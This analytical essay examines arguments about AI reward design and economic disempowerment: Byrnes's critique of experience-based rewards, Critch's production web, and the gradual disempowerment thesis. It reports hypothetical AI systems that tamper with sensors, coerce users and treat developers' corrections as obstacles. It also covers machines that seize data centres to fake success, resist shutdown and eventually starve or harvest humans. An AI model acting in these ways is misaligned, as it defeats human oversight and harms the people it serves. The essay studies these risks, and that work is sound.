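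Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, responded with *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful future AI will probably learn in roughly this way, but thinks the proposed rewards would be disastrous. An AI rewarded for its user's heart rate, sleep and steps could force the user to exercise forever under threat of death, or attach the step tracker to a paint shaker and drug the user to sleep. If the reward included signs of happiness, the AI could force people to show those signs or alter people to show them more often.

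In one of Byrnes's examples, the AI forces someone to exercise, so it needs that person alive. In another, it shakes the tracker with a paint shaker and needs only the tracker. Measuring bodies instead of opinions therefore does not solve the problem of tampering, because the AI can still manipulate the instrument that takes the reading.

Discussing the danger in a podcast, Silver suggested that an AI whose overall goal was human wellbeing would notice people's distress and switch to a different mixture of rewards. He did not claim to have the answers, and said much more research was needed. Byrnes replies that developers would have to write that overall goal as a reward function, and that nobody knows how. If every available mixture leads to dangerous behaviour, a clever way of choosing among them doesn't help.

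Silver and Sutton disagree with Byrnes about whether people can correct the reward in time. A reward that would be terrible if an AI pursued it for a century may do little harm in a week, and Silver and Sutton expect user feedback to change it before the harm grows. They also note that real-world trials take time, which may slow AI's progress. Byrnes accepts that developers can switch off a misbehaving AI, edit the reward and try again, and that this works well today. He expects this to fail once an AI is good enough at planning to treat the developers' corrections as an obstacle. He thinks limiting the reward to the next hour might reduce the danger but would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

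Byrnes does not make the same claim about present chatbots, whose kindness he thinks is mostly what it appears to be because they learned to behave by imitating human writing. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that the old failures will return with future agents because developers write reward functions in code rather than ordinary language. Rubrics weaken that argument somewhat, since a developer can now write "do not frighten the patient" and have a model apply it. But the reward is then the model's verdict, and an agent that pursues it has the same reason to look for the model's mistakes as an agent that pursues a predicted satisfaction score has to look for mistakes in the prediction.

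Silver and Sutton's way of correcting a bad reward needs living people who can show concern. The reward itself may not need living people, because the possible signals Silver and Sutton list include profit, sales and energy consumption, as well as pain, hunger and exam results.

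## Measures of output and profit that no person has to report

A steelworks can record its output and profit without asking anyone's opinion, so the argument from need does not directly apply to a system that optimises either number. Such systems are likely to be common, because companies already pursue both and will want AI to help.

People still affect output and profit figures, because firms depend on people for more than reporting them. In an economy run by machines, people's safety could depend on how long firms still need them.

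### How a company's profit depends on people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to function. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and pay for labour about 60%. The two figures overlap because people spend much of what they earn. Even a firm whose managers cared only about profit would struggle to find staff or buyers if it treated everyone badly.

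| People as | What they can do to a firm | How they could lose this influence |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Quit or strike | Machines do the work |
| Customers | Stop buying | Automated firms buy most of what it makes |
| Shareholders | Replace the managers | They can no longer follow what the firm is doing |
| Voters | Elect a government that taxes or regulates it | The government comes to depend on automated firms |

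At present, even a firm that never sells to the public depends on people's spending. A mine sells ore to a steelworks, which sells steel to a carmaker, which sells cars to families. If families stopped buying cars, the mine would sell less ore. But the mine could instead sell ore to a company that builds robots, and that company could sell robots to the mine. Both firms could grow and make a profit without a family buying anything.

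GDP would not show the change, because it counts the machines and buildings that firms buy as well as what people consume. A country with no government spending or foreign trade might produce 100 units a year, of which people consume 70 and firms invest 30. Some years later it might produce 1,000 units, of which people consume 5 and firms invest 995. GDP would have risen tenfold, so a system that optimised it would score very well, even though consumption would have fallen by 93%.

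### Critch's production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described how an economy like this might arise. His story begins with software that helps managers. The software manages staff so well that managers can hand over almost their whole job, and companies that don't automate fall behind.

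The most automated companies negotiate faster than the rest and increasingly trade with each other. Mining, construction and utility firms join up with factories whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that can run without any outside company. One firm then develops software that can do engineering, including work on the management software. Within a few years, machines have replaced all the workers at most of these companies, and the workers have left with very generous retirement packages.

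Each company now roughly maximises production in its industry, though its true objective is a mass of learned settings nobody can interpret. People get plenty of cheap goods. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks run by humans are too slow, so regulators lose the paper trail they relied on. Even worried board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. Competition cases against the companies are also hard to bring, because they depend on showing harm to consumers, who are getting bargains.

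Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are too well defended to shut down, and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to keep people content, so less and less of what they do benefits anyone. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't, until humans can no longer survive.

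The companies in Critch's story can report their output accurately, and people die because output doesn't measure whether they are alive. In Christiano's story of the same year, by contrast, machines seize the cameras and data centres to secure a false record of success.

Critch also tells other versions with the same ending, in which engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate to keep up. In the fastest version, software traders win people over with free houses, which robots are building at 100,000 a day by the end of the first year. In the second year they begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories.

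Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and someone who wanders off will hurry to catch up. In the production web, competition keeps the process going, so shutting down one company's AI would achieve little if a rival took its place.

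The story depends on the most efficient firms usually winning. But large firms can stay inefficient for years, and customers or governments can turn against a firm that automates too aggressively. This might only slow the process, but that would give people more time to stop it.

### Christiano's question about shareholders

In the comments beneath the essay, Christiano asked why these companies would stop serving their owners. An automated company that worked for its shareholders could compete as hard as any other and make as much money. It would spend that money on what shareholders wanted, which presumably includes food and air. Competition may force a company to produce a lot, but it doesn't determine who benefits. He also wondered why an automated chief executive wouldn't tell its board where things were heading.

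Critch replied that the board would have given up those conversations to keep pace with its rivals. At first the automated chief executive meets the directors regularly, and they correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the chief executive to act without consulting them. Even if it warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the other boards would stop doing this, but they fail to agree to stop together.

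Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and small shortfalls can compound. If a company hands over its decisions a hundred times, and each handover preserves 99% of what the directors wanted, only about 37% is left at the end. This calculation assumes that nobody corrects the errors along the way, as the directors were meant to do at board meetings.

Christiano answered that a system is plainly misaligned if it knows that some of its actions will kill people and behaves well only when they can check it. Researchers who try to make an AI do what its owner wants are already working to prevent this. He seems right. A chief executive loyal enough to warn its directors about slightly worse decisions should also warn them that they will run out of air. Critch's story is more plausible if the machines don't foresee the result, or if they warn the boards and the boards still can't agree on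 what to do.

Other commenters thought loyal machines could arrange the agreement themselves, since they would negotiate better than the boards. Critch expected them to succeed mainly with simple aims. Two companies can easily agree on a deal that increases production for both, but "safeguarding human values" is much harder to write into a contract. His objection seems weaker when the aim is survival, because a limit on how much farmland companies may take is fairly easy to write down and check.

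### What it costs to look after people early on

Christiano and Critch agreed that supporting humanity would cost very little in the long run, but disagreed about how much a company or country could gain at the start by ignoring people's needs.

Christiano thought that ruthless investors would pull ahead extremely slowly. He estimated that if everyone else saved 99% of their income and you saved only 95%, your share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. The fall may be smaller. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved, you would lose about 31% of your share by then, and the economy would have to grow about 28-million-fold to halve it.

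Critch accepted that the long-run loss was tiny but worried about the early years. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. Some businesses in A start putting efficiency above everything else, too subtly for leaders to call a summit about it. A pulls ahead and begins to threaten B, so B lets similar businesses grow. Each step brings a small advantage, and these advantages accumulate.

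A simple model shows why the starting point matters. Suppose two countries each produce 100 units a year and would double their output every year if they invested all of it. One of them invests everything. The other sets aside a fixed amount, c, to support its people and invests the rest, so its output after n years is

c + (100 − c) × 2ⁿ

If c is 10, the second country's output after ten years is 92,170 units, compared with 102,400 for its rival. It is about 10% smaller, or roughly eight weeks behind, and the lag then stays about the same. By then, supporting its people takes only about 0.01% of its output. If c is 70, close to the share of American GDP that consumers spend today, the second country is about 70% smaller than its rival, or 21 months behind.

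The model supports Christiano's view if people need only enough to survive, because even a poor country might survive being eight weeks behind. It supports Critch's view if people insist on keeping their present standard of living, or if a war breaks out while the gap is large. Companies are more fragile than countries, because a firm with a small profit margin could go bankrupt if it alone had to pay for people's food. A government could solve this by taxing every firm at the same rate, but firms might then move to a country with lower taxes.

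Christiano asked why people who cared about human wellbeing could not invest as cleverly as everyone else. Critch replied that the easiest way for them to gain influence would often be to copy the ruthless businesses or buy shares in them, which would help those businesses spread. He also expected the ruthless businesses in different countries to cooperate because they shared a simple goal. Christiano doubted this because an American firm that gave its best methods to Chinese competitors would lose money, and competition should weed out such firms. Critch gave no convincing example of this cooperation, and the claim remains the weakest part of his case.

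Shulman added that a few governments control most of the world's wealth and military power, and that they already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Leaders with honest AI advisers would learn that they and their families were going to die, and would have strong reason to make a deal. In 2021, Critch still put the chance of extinction through this kind of race between two or more cultures at 10% or more this century. He gave at most about 3% to a takeover by a single power. Both figures were personal estimates, not derived from a model.

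### Gradual disempowerment

Critch's companies have objectives that differ from what their owners want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even without an AI that seeks power. As machines become better than people at work, government and culture, institutions need people less and so have less reason to serve them. When people lose influence in one area, they can also lose it in others. For example, firms that no longer need workers may use their wealth to influence a government, which may then weaken the laws that protected people from those firms.

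A government that needs its citizens' taxes has to keep them reasonably productive and cooperative. One that lives on oil revenue has less need to listen to them, and AI could put many governments in the same position. Some oil states look after their citizens generously, though, so people can lose this influence without losing an income. The rulers of oil states are also human, and still need other humans to serve as soldiers and police.

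Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people have a shrinking share of power but may be richer than they are today, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs because machines outbid them for land and energy. They consider human extinction a plausible result. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, also treats extinction as the extreme case.

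Price changes can cause deaths that nobody intends. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that many people starved in Bengal in 1943 because wages fell far behind food prices, not mainly because food was short. Historians dispute how large the shortage was. Sen also observed that functioning democracies with a free press do not have major famines, because governments fear the voters. Voters might therefore protect people long after employers stopped needing them.

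*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that Matthew Barnett, who studies the economics of AI, puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence level at about 33% within 20 years and 67% within a century. Barnett thinks the economy could meanwhile grow by 25% a year or more. People could still live on investments or payments from the state, so these wage estimates are not forecasts of starvation.

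The habit of leaving judgements to AI could also weaken people's influence, as Sharma and colleagues explain in their study of conversations with Claude. A team of people and AI might produce work that reflects human values less well than a purely human team's would, but still win the business if it were faster. The study does not measure whether this is happening across the economy.

### Whether people would let it happen

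In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson rates these scenarios as about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He argues that giving decisions to aligned AI could be good for people, because humans are selfish and often incompetent. He also suggests that people could deal with problems as they arise, and that those who lose their jobs could keep their wealth by having AI systems invest for them, as fund managers do today.

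Defenders of the theory answer that living on investments is less secure than it sounds. A pensioner who loses her pension may starve because she can't earn more, as a worker who loses her savings can. Everyone would be in the pensioner's position, relying on the state to protect their property or pay them an allowance. Defenders also compare this to the British monarchy, where officials still collect taxes in the king's name but he has almost no say in how the government spends them. People might end up owning the economy in the same nominal sense.

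The example also supports the critics. British kings lost much of their power through civil war, an invasion and threats of revolution, and they could see they were losing it. If AI had to take power from people the same way, that would be much more like an ordinary takeover than a gradual decline.

Giving everybody a loyal AI assistant would help, but perhaps not enough. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* points out that states and corporations also act strategically and would get AI too. In its hypothetical example, individuals start with 60% of the world's power, and corporations and states with 20% each. If AI made individuals three times as capable and corporations and states nine times as capable, individuals' share would fall to a third. It would stay at 60% if everyone gained equally, so the result depends on who benefits most.

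The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such theories describe societies that slide towards disaster without resisting. He says that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the problem but omit feedback that would slow it. People who believed that AI threatened them might form movements, demand new laws or refuse to use it. Jedlička expects serious conflict even before the most advanced AI arrives, because people anticipate it.

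Resistance is a good reason to doubt any smooth path from automation to extinction, but it works best while people still have something to withhold. A general strike can force a government to give way if the country needs workers, and a boycott can hurt a company that sells to the public. Neither would do much to a firm in the production web. In the version where banks automate, some people ask their governments to shut the web down. The governments find that this would mean a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on those companies, so they do nothing.

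*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people could also remain numerous and prosperous after losing all realistic means of regaining control. They would then go extinct only if something took away the food, water or air they need.

### Where this fits among the ways everyone could die

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) groups omnicide scenarios, in which all or almost all humans are killed, by who, if anyone, intended to kill.

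| Who intends to kill | Critch and Tsimerman's example |
|---|---|
| No one | Owners turn farmland over to solar panels, and people starve |
| States | Automated defences turn a border conflict into a world war |
| Institutions | A robotics company fighting governments releases deadly germs |
| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse an attack in simulated worlds, then carry it out |
| AI systems | AI rulers harvest people for fuel and building materials |

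The production web belongs in the first row. Critch and Tsimerman's own example adds a political route to the same outcome. Robots become popular companions, gain legal rights and eventually outnumber human consumers and voters. Farming becomes less profitable than covering the land with solar panels. People protest, but they have no money or votes that matter. Robots kill some violent protesters as pests, and most of the others starve or die from other side effects of the machine economy.

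In the scenario, humanoid robots become commonplace from 2027 and take over most jobs in 2030. These dates already look too early, but the order of events matters more. People lose their economic value first, then their political power, and finally their food. A law protecting farmland would be easiest to pass before people lost their political power.

The example in which AI systems intend to kill is closer to the argument from need. After a war, AI rulers need the survivors only for their labour. The rulers keep them comfortable and entertained while secretly building an economy that can run without people, and harvest everyone once it is ready.

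Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through falling birth rates, because they are concerned with killing. People in an economy run by machines might survive on small allowances but be unable to afford children. Their numbers could then dwindle over centuries without a famine or an attack, as in the slow extinction that Clarke described.

### What this means for the argument from need

The production web is not a counterexample to the argument from need, which was never about systems that count goods.

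However, it limits how safe people would be if they built an AI that needed their reports. Suppose the hospital system still needs real patients, never tampers with its surveys and aims to keep everyone healthy for a century. It has to buy food and electricity in the same market as the automated companies. If its patients have no income and the government has no money, those companies can outbid it. The system would predict the famine but could not prevent it, so the argument's fourth premise would be false.

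Competition could also eliminate the system itself. Investors might choose a company that repairs machines over one that spends its budget on nurses, so the hospital could close even though nothing was wrong with its objective.

The argument from disapproval has a related weakness here. Judges would reject a plan if they watched a video of it killing everyone. But the production web destroys farmland through thousands of separate deals, and a video of any one deal might show only a field of solar panels. Judges could reject these deals only if they saw the combined effect.

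The argument from need is stronger if the system that needs people also has power over the rest of the economy. A government AI that optimised the reported life satisfaction of all its living citizens would have a reason to protect farmland and tax automated firms to pay for food. If it could enforce those rules, people could survive alongside companies that had no use for them. This would require the AI to control enough land, food and military force to win a conflict with those companies, and it would still have to get its reports from real people.
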